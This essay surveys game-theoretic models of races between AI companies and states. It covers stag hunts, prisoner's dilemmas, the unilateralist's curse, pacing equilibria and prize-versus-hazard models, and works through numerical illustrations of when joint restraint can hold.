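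The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In a race with this structure, each side wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Both holding back and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An agreement to hold back can still fail, because a side that fears its rival will race has good reason to race too. But if each side can see that the other is complying, neither needs the threat of a penalty to keep to the agreement.

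The race is a deadlock if even one side would rather both raced than both held back. Better inspections would not help, because that side does not want an agreement. The other side would have to persuade it that the race is dangerous, or offer it something in return for holding back.

Most writers describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, models capability races this way but treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the dilemma as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure.

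However, the formula does not show that both countries lose by racing. Suppose the multiple is one half and the race takes both from a capability of 10 to 20. Each country's security rises from 5 to 10, so by this measure they are in a deadlock, where both do better if both race than if both hold back. The race would make both less secure only if the multiple were above 1. The formula also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, which is the main reason to think that everyone loses.

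Dasdan (2025) makes a more sweeping case in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance. He lists five conditions for a tragedy of this kind, including that racing is the better choice whatever others do and that agreements are hard to enforce. He thinks AI meets all five and will be harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were. As evidence he cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about limits. But drones mainly endanger the enemy, and an army would be slower to build them if they had a one in ten chance of destroying its own country. People disagree about whether advanced AI poses that kind of risk to its developers.

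### An example with numbers

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks the prisoner's dilemma can make the situation look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the world order that follows is somewhere between the one you want and the one the rival wants.

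The result depends on how much you value each order, which Carlsmith does not specify. The payoffs and thresholds below are illustrative and build on his three risks, but they are not his figures. Let a world shaped by your country be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world shaped by the rival *v*. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. If both go slowly and humanity survives, the world is worth the average of the two orders' values, (1 + *v*)/2.

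| Your payoff | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.25 + 0.2*v* | 0.5 |
| You go slowly | 0.4*v* | 0.45 + 0.45*v* |

If both rush, for instance, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. Your chance of surviving is 50% if you finish first and 40% if the rival does. Your expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4*v*, or 0.25 + 0.2*v*.

If the rival rushes, you should rush too, unless you like its world better than your own. If the rival goes slowly, rushing gives you 0.5 and going slowly gives you 0.45 + 0.45*v*. So the game depends on *v*:

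- **Above 1/9**, you would rather go slowly with a slow rival, and the game is a stag hunt.
- **Between −0.8 and 1/9**, you would rush against a slow rival but still prefer joint slowing to a joint race, so it is a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Below −0.8**, you prefer the joint race, and the game is a deadlock.

A government could think its rival's world order only a fifth as good as its own and still want both sides to hold back. It would end up in a deadlock only if it considered the rival's order far worse than extinction. Some people talk about foreign domination that way, but few governments have acted as if they believed it.

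This encouraging result depends heavily on the assumption that going slowly reduces the risk to 10%. If it only reduced the risk to 40%, the slow world would be worth 0.3 + 0.3*v*, and you would hold back with a slow rival only if *v* were above two thirds. Two governments that agreed about everything else could still be playing different games if they disagreed about how much a delay reduces the risk.

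Even in a stag hunt, going slowly is the better choice only if you are fairly confident that your rival will do the same. You need to think the chance is at least 46% at *v* = 0.5, and at least 84% at *v* = 0.2. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, since a country that announces that its opponents will surely defect gives them a reason to defect.

He also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which going slowly is the only sensible choice for both sides. That could happen if a second country's rush added a new risk to the first country's, for instance because their alignment methods could fail separately. If *v* = 0.5 and each order is equally likely when humanity survives a joint race, staying slow against a rushing rival is better if the joint race carries an extinction risk above about 73%, but very few experts are that pessimistic.

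### Why Grace rejects the "arms race"

Carlsmith takes much of this argument from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace treats a classic arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In her example, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from its rival. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up 1 unit poorer than if neither had.

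She then changes the example so that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. Nobody who understands these rules would build, whatever the rival did. Her third version falls between these two and is a stag hunt. If one or both sides build, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 units, and if they survive, a side that built alone takes the other's 10. Building alone is worth −1 on average, so each side does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, a side loses 10 by holding back but only 6 on average by building too.

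With Grace's payoffs, the arms race returns if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and building makes no sense if it is above 90%. She stresses that the numbers are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If that loss were 100 units and nothing else changed, the arms race would end once the risk reached about 8%. So a fairly small risk can end the arms race if people think extinction is much worse than coming second.

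Grace goes further and argues that racing may be a mistake even when the rival is racing. She built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and some of its safety work also helps its rival. In one case, the rival puts everything into capability and is somewhat more likely than you to waste a good outcome. A badly controlled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your best choice in her model is still to put everything into safety, even though these assumptions seem to favor racing.

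This happens because the rival gets half the value of your safety work. You give up any chance of winning, but you make the rival's victory much safer, which is better than winning unsafely yourself. Grace says her models "probably aren't very good", and this one fails if the rival ignores your research. A company that keeps its best safety methods secret, or whose rival cannot use them, has much less reason to follow her advice. Still, she has shown that the argument "they are racing, so we must" needs more support than people usually give it.

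### Actors who do not believe in the danger

The argument so far assumes that both sides think rushing is dangerous. Suppose your rival believes that superintelligence carries a 2% extinction risk whoever builds it first, and that going slowly would remove that risk. Rushing against a slow opponent is worth 0.98 to the rival, and joint slowing is worth 0.5 + 0.5*v*. It would hold back with you only if *v* were above 0.96, meaning that it valued your world order almost as much as its own.

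At *v* = 0.5, your payoffs form a stag hunt and your rival's form a prisoner's dilemma. The rival will rush whatever you do, so your best response is to rush too. By your estimate, the resulting race carries a 55% chance of extinction. By the rival's estimate, the race is worth 0.735 and joint slowing would have been worth 0.75, a loss of only 0.015.

The rival might still sign an enforceable agreement if it lost nothing by slowing down. But if delay took away more than 2% of the value it expected from the slow world, perhaps through later medicines or slower growth, it would prefer that both race, and you would be in a deadlock. Carlsmith accepts that a rival who does not believe in the danger can prevent an agreement in this way. Showing the rival convincing evidence of the danger would probably achieve more than offering it a better inspection system.

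With several developers, the most optimistic one may decide for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that this can cause harm even if nobody is selfish. They imagine several actors who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the step's value to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one overestimates the value badly enough to act.

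Suppose the true value of going ahead is −1 and each actor's error in estimating it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Among ten unselfish developers deciding whether to train a dangerous model, nine could correctly decide against it and the tenth could train it anyway.

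Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and decide together. If they cannot talk, each should consider that an actor who is alone in favouring going ahead has usually made a mistake. In one of their examples, an actor should take a step only if it estimates the step's value to be at least 0.54 when one other actor could take the same step, or at least about 1 when three others could.

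The curse can also work against restraint agreements. If a treaty takes effect only when every country ratifies it, a single country that underestimates the treaty's value can block it. A treaty that began with a smaller group of countries would avoid this problem but leave the others free to race.

The strength of the curse in AI depends on how independent the developers' judgments are. They read much of the same research, so they may all be wrong together, which makes the number of developers matter less. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. This is a fair objection to distrusting lone action in general. The record is less reassuring about a step that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive to record the failure.

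### More teams and more information

The best-known mathematical model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016), treats safety as a matter of degree. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

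A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. Enmity therefore corresponds to 1 − *v* in the example above. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Each extra win gains it *s* × *e*, because it succeeds in place of a rival. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*); if this exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. As in a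 prisoner's dilemma, all five would be better off at full safety, but each would then gain by cutting its own safety slightly.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. If all the capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, which Armstrong and colleagues call Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader can remove the incentive to do this by choosing *s* = Δ/*e*, so a leader with a small lead has to take large risks to keep it.

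The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the danger because each has less chance of winning safely and rivals are closer together. But adding teams can lower the danger when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At *μ* = 4 and enmity *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a group of five is more likely to include a strong and therefore careful team. If *μ* and enmity are both low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

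Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Their model is less useful for deciding whether to race at all, because one team always builds the AI and no team can gain by waiting for better safety methods. The result about ignorance also has limited practical use, because developers in 2026 can test each other's released models within hours and can't be kept from knowing what those models can do.

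In this model even a tiny lead guarantees victory, which makes close rivals especially dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so the one with the better score is more likely to win but can still lose. How much a better score helps depends on the race's "decisiveness". In a more decisive race, a state gains more by cutting corners, and the danger is usually greater.

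The conclusion about public information changes when luck helps decide who wins. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small performance lead strongly affects who wins. In their main illustration, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once a performance lead of 0.1, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. They agree with the earlier model that states are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own.

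They also consider races in which either side's carelessness can cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its care partly benefits its rival and cannot prevent the rival's accidents. This seems closer to AI in 2026, when several companies were running powerful agents long before anyone had won the race.

Two Cold War cases offer some support. In 1957 the U.S. Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have prevented much of that build-up. In the space race, however, information sped up the competition. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into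 orbit in January 1958. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit and because a failed satellite launch endangers very few people.

For AI, the findings mean that openness about capability could help or hurt, depending on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth. Companies that believe in recursive self-improvement think a small lead could be worth a great deal, which would make such openness riskier. But rivals can hardly trust an agreement without some openness. Inspectors could ease this conflict by confirming that each side is keeping to it without publishing how capable its best models are.

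### What would show which game it is

The race between companies and countries is weak evidence that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because two players in a stag hunt who expect the worst of each other will also race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The cities don't know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and seeing other cities pull theirs in does not make it a good idea.

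Rivals' responses to a credible offer to hold back would be more informative. A side that holds back once it knows its rival is doing so, with no penalty for cheating, is probably in a stag hunt. A side that will only accept a deal that penalizes either side for cheating is probably in a prisoner's dilemma. A side that refuses even an enforceable deal on equal terms is probably in a deadlock, though it may just doubt that the enforcement would work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the additional options that rivals have when they can watch and respond to each other over many rounds.

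Nobody has yet made the leading developers or governments such an offer, and their statements are weak evidence of how they would respond. A company that planned to race regardless would still gain by telling its rivals that it would slow down if they did. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, but a company that only wanted a reputation for restraint might accept a delay that short, as might one that wanted joint restraint.

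If rushing adds an extinction risk that going slowly removes, a government with a slow rival does best to hold back when that risk is greater than (1 − *v*)/2, where *v* is the value it places on the rival's world order. At *v* = 0.5, the risk would have to be above 25%. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. At a 10% risk, a government would hold back only if *v* were above 0.8, and at a 5% risk, only if it were above 0.9. So if leaders share the typical researcher's view, the prisoner's dilemma may be the right model for hostile states, though it is the wrong one for people as worried as Carlsmith's example assumes.

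The prisoner's dilemma may be a poor model for two American companies. Their leaders might value a world shaped by the other company almost as much as one shaped by their own. A small risk of disaster would then be enough to make the race a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to be safe if the other is. But money gives them a reason to develop unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies earn 2 points each per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 each if both are safe. In a prisoner's dilemma both would earn more by being safe, so each round alone is a deadlock instead. Over the whole game, which also has a prize of 100 points, two safe companies expect 59 points each and two unsafe ones 68, before counting the chance of disaster. Joint safety has the higher expected score once unsafe development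 carries a risk of disaster above about 13%.

In that game, a disaster wipes out only the points of the company that suffers it (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). A real loss of control would harm everyone. That makes joint safety more valuable, but it also means a careful company can lose everything through its rival's mistake.

The evidence about the United States and China is thinner still. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued the same a year earlier. They add that a race could cause a war, for instance by making each side fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. The risk of war is another harm of both sides racing, and it makes a deadlock less likely if leaders take it seriously. They quote President Trump's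 declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he does not take the risk seriously, or that he wants others to think he doesn't.

The game can also change with the kind of restraint proposed. Amodei, for example, would still have reasons to oppose a pause even if China paused too. If a government shared his view, talks on an indefinite pause would deadlock however good the inspections were, but that government might gladly accept a slower pace if its rival did too. Negotiators should therefore ask about several specific limits, each with a stated length and conditions, before concluding that the other side only wants to win.

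## Models of racing and slowing over time

Real companies can switch between racing and holding back every month, watch their rivals, and speed up again if a rival cheats, which reduces what cheating can gain. In a one-off game, a company that secretly races while its rival holds back keeps the whole advantage. But if the rival notices after a month and starts racing too, the first company has gained a month's lead and restarted a race that both wanted to avoid.

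Both sides also have a reason to wait, because safety research can continue while capabilities stand still. Economists and political scientists have built several models with one or both of these features. In some, firms can pace themselves without government intervention, while in others a voluntary pledge collapses immediately. The results differ mostly because of a few assumptions.

### Two firms that can watch each other

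In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily develop AI at a safe pace. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, and it rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

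There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate can rise as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate

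exp(α*A* − β*B*).

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

They compare racing, in which both firms always run at full speed, with pacing, in which two firms that are level stay exactly at the safety threshold. If one firm is ahead under pacing, it may stop and let the other catch up. When the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the threshold, the outcome depends on λ:

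- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- **Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α**, both are equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These cutoffs reflect the profits that firms lose by slowing down. For each unit of time that both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up 1 − *g* units of capability, which lowers its later profits by a proportion of about (1 − *g*)(α − β), but both avoid the hazard λ. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more, about (1 − *g*)α, because its rival ends up no less capable than before. Between the cutoffs, a slowdown is worthwhile only if both firms slow down.

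If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms. The cutoffs stay the same.

### An example with numbers

Let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, with time measured in years. Let the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.3 a year. These numbers are illustrative.

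If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but a disaster may end them. With a yearly disaster rate of λ, each firm is then worth 1/(0.1 + λ) times its current yearly profit. Both firms are therefore worth more if they pace when λ is above 0.1, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year.

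That calculation compares what the firms would earn if they acted together, but it does not show whether either would keep to the slower pace. In this model, the lower equilibrium cutoff is also 0.1, because a firm that starts level with its rival can always get at least the value of joint racing by racing alone. But racing remains an equilibrium until λ reaches 0.25, so between 0.1 and 0.25 the firms can be stuck in a race that both value less than pacing.

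| Hazard rate while racing (λ) | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium if nothing is hidden | Longest hiding time at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 0.11 | 5 | 4.8 | Either | 0.34 years |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4.0 | Either | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Either | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing | Any |

The rows marked "Either" resemble a stag hunt, so two firms that each expect the other to pace can keep pacing without a regulator. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for voluntary restraint, but it holds only if the danger is fairly high and both firms can see it.

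Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less by waiting for it. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.1, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at λ = 0.15. Patience also helps if the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

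A higher hazard also favors pacing, so a discovery that halved the hazard λ from 0.3 to 0.15, without making the threshold rise any faster, would make racing an equilibrium again.

Whether firms stop racing also depends on where they start. At λ = 0.2, two equally capable firms would stop and wait for safety to catch up if they were no more than about 0.8 units of capability above the threshold, a wait of up to 1.6 years. If they were further above it, they would keep racing, because a long pause would mean giving up too much growth while their existing models remained dangerous. If today's AI is already far beyond what safety research can handle, self-interest may no longer be enough to stop the race.

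Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know where the threshold is. No AI company can measure it, and a company that wants to keep going will be tempted to believe it is still below the threshold. Even perfect cooperation would not always be safe. For some values, including a λ of 0.15 here, the firms can both earn more by taking turns moving ahead of safety than by pacing. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

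### What rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh also account for the months that companies spend using new AI models internally. They let each firm hide a new AI model for a fixed time *L* before deploying it. Until the firm deploys it, the AI model earns nothing and creates no danger, and the rival does not know about it.

A firm can now break the agreed pace for *L* years before anyone notices. Its rival then starts racing too, but cannot close the gap because both firms are moving at full speed. The cheating firm keeps a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) until a disaster occurs. If *L* is two years in the example above, that lead would be one unit of capability, enough to raise the cheating firm's profits by about 65%.

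Pacing can therefore last only if the hiding time is below the limit in the last column of the table. That limit is 4.6 years at λ = 0.2 but only about four months at λ = 0.11. If AI development and everything else in the example ran four times as fast, the limits would fall to 14 months and one month. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the limits in this way.

When firms can hide their models for longer, the middle region becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Whether rivals need penalties or only trust therefore depends partly on how soon each finds out what the other is doing. Above λ = 0.25, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay, but once they can hide models, joint racing is also a possible outcome at every hazard rate.

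Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators such as METR. For this to work, evaluators would have to tell rivals how fast a company's capabilities are growing, not just certify that its released models are safe.

### The prize and the shared danger

Three labs might race because each wants to win, or because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. To separate these causes, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft.

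Each lab chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps to it. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and Gan calls this motive the contest. Racing for the prize gains the industry as a whole nothing, because one lab wins it however fast they all go.

The other motive comes from what he calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys all three labs' businesses, but each lab counts only its own loss. If one lab's extra speed adds $30 billion to the industry's expected losses, split equally among the three, that lab counts only $10 billion.

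Gan measures how much danger a lab could avoid by taking a month longer. He adds up the hazard rate over the whole takeoff and calls the reduction from one more month of delay the "value of a month". Labs keep slowing down until this value falls to a hurdle, which depends on who decides:

- **A common rule** for all labs has a hurdle of *r*, the monthly discount rate.
- **Labs deciding separately, with no prize for speed**, have a hurdle of *Nr*, where *N* is the number of labs.
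- **Racing labs** have a hurdle of *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the labs' total value and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning.

In Gan's baseline, *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25% a month, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdles are then 0.25%, 0.75% and about 8.3%. A racing lab would reject a month's delay that reduced total hazard by 8%, although the three labs together would benefit from any month's delay that reduced it by more than 0.25%.

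| Gan's scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

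The 69-month rule would almost abolish capability research. The takeoff still ends in under six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so they end up with about 2,900 times as much as they started with. A lab that secretly used 1% of that compute for research would exceed its allowance 17-fold, so inspectors would need to catch even small diversions. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what a government might attempt, but the probability of catastrophe is still almost 50%.

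Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. However, the contest's share depends on whether it is removed before or after labs start counting all the danger they create. If each lab first counted all that danger but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the improvement. The two motives multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives any benefit from speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.

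### What different policies would do in Gan's model

If a government made every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, but a common limit on research with the same safety share would reduce it to 4.1%. Labs would also speed up if safety research became 25% more productive, so the risk would fall to 66% instead of the 63% it would reach if they kept their old pace. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord, which asks companies for safety audits but does not limit their speed.

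One lab acting alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps no matter who wins, and speed up if it is less. This threshold is three times that value with three labs and 15 times with five. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold, so the rivals would barely react to a small cut.

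In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into research. With three, each puts in 50%, and with four, 95%, the most the model allows. These figures assume that when all labs move at a given pace, the danger does not grow with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may spend a smaller share on research as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

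In Gan's model, sharing every discovery would slow labs as much as a common rule. Under his ideal form of open source, each lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead, and each lab's research affects its own danger and arrival date in the same proportion as everybody else's. Real open releases come late and leave out much of a company's research, which brings back the race. They also reach foreign rivals, which Gan does not consider. His model also leaves out what criminals might do with published methods, because it treats catastrophe as a loss of control.

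### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and sets κ so that this is their best choice. The model therefore calculates how much labs must care about winning if they race that fast, but it cannot predict how fast they will race.

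The results are less dramatic if AI is less dangerous. At a full-speed risk of 25%, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the improvement if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it last. On average across the two orders, the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

If the risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed pace, because labs would already race faster than that by discounting the future and ignoring most of the danger they pose to one another. Someone who accepts the 5–10% risk estimates from surveys of AI researchers can therefore explain the race without the contest. Gan points out that the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the overall risk those surveys ask about. Even so, a moderate sceptic could reasonably reject his baseline.

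The fit to the assumed pace also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if a 12-month safety pause would leave the risk above about 49%. Labs can still race when the fit fails. If the takeoff is short and κ keeps its original value, they race even harder, at 95% of compute.

A more serious limitation is that each lab picks one research share for the whole takeoff, so no lab can detect cheating and respond to it. A voluntary limit on speed therefore cannot hold in Gan's model, while the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can sometimes keep to one. Gan's labs also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, although current sales are one of the main reasons real companies release new models quickly.

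### Waiting for a safer version

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can each deploy a new weapon or strategic system now or wait. The technology becomes safer as they learn about it. Knowledge has three levels, and a state at the highest level can deploy safely. In each period, a state has some chance of moving up one level. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, the enmity between them.

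In this model a close race can be safer than an unequal one. Take a simplified version of the choice in the model, in which the weaker state is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an illustrative 20% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it still loses. The state would deploy if *e* were above 0.35. With only a 5% chance of winning, it would deploy only if *e* were above 0.69. If the state caught up with the leader, it could have the same chance of winning with a safer design, so it might take less risk.

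Stafford and colleagues worry most about a rival that is behind, hostile and still capable of winning. If the rival is only moderately hostile or has little hope of winning, it waits, and the danger rises if it later catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, where nobody can wait, a small lead is dangerous because the leader has to cut safety to keep it.

Safety improvements can also make this race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with *e* = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to stop waiting and always deploy their most powerful version. Further reductions below 17% do help, because the states are already taking the greatest risk they can. A complete reversal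 is not inevitable, since Gan's labs offset only about a quarter to a third of the safety gain. Lowering enmity is more reliable, because in the two-state model it never increases the lowest risk the states can reach.

The paper concentrates on the safest equilibrium when there are several. Real states might do worse, especially if neither expects the other to wait.

### Racing for something that is not worth winning

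Firms may keep racing even when they would all prefer that nobody built AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts more of its resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical market size, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

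An example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how this can happen. AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm. The chance of catastrophe is 12% whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.88 − 1.2 = −0.32 on average, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −1.2. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it competes, so it may as well try to win.

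A company that warns about AI and builds it anyway may sincerely fear it and want a law that slows every developer, itself included. The model does not show that any particular company is sincere, since a firm that only wanted to hurt its smaller rivals might ask for the same law.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's restraint than Gan is. If a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. The commitment must be credible because rivals have no reason to respond to a promise the firm can quietly break. In a market with few firms, giving each one more resources can also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work while moving faster. A tax on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in such a market.

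### Why the models disagree

All of these models include conditions under which everyone would gain by slowing down together, but each actor races when it decides alone. None implies that a race is always unavoidable. Higher rewards for being first, or greater fear of the rival, generally make restraint harder.

The two models reach different conclusions about openness mainly because they give rivals different chances to respond. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose a safety level once, and openness can be dangerous if the race is very decisive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, openness helps because a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and fear of that response discourages cheating. Openness is therefore more promising for companies that can change course within weeks than for states that have already committed to a crash programme.

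The number of competitors also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms, which can watch and punish each other directly. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that races with more competitors are faster. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can delay the use of AI, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. They find premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The delay applies to deployment, and firms might still develop AI quickly in the meantime.

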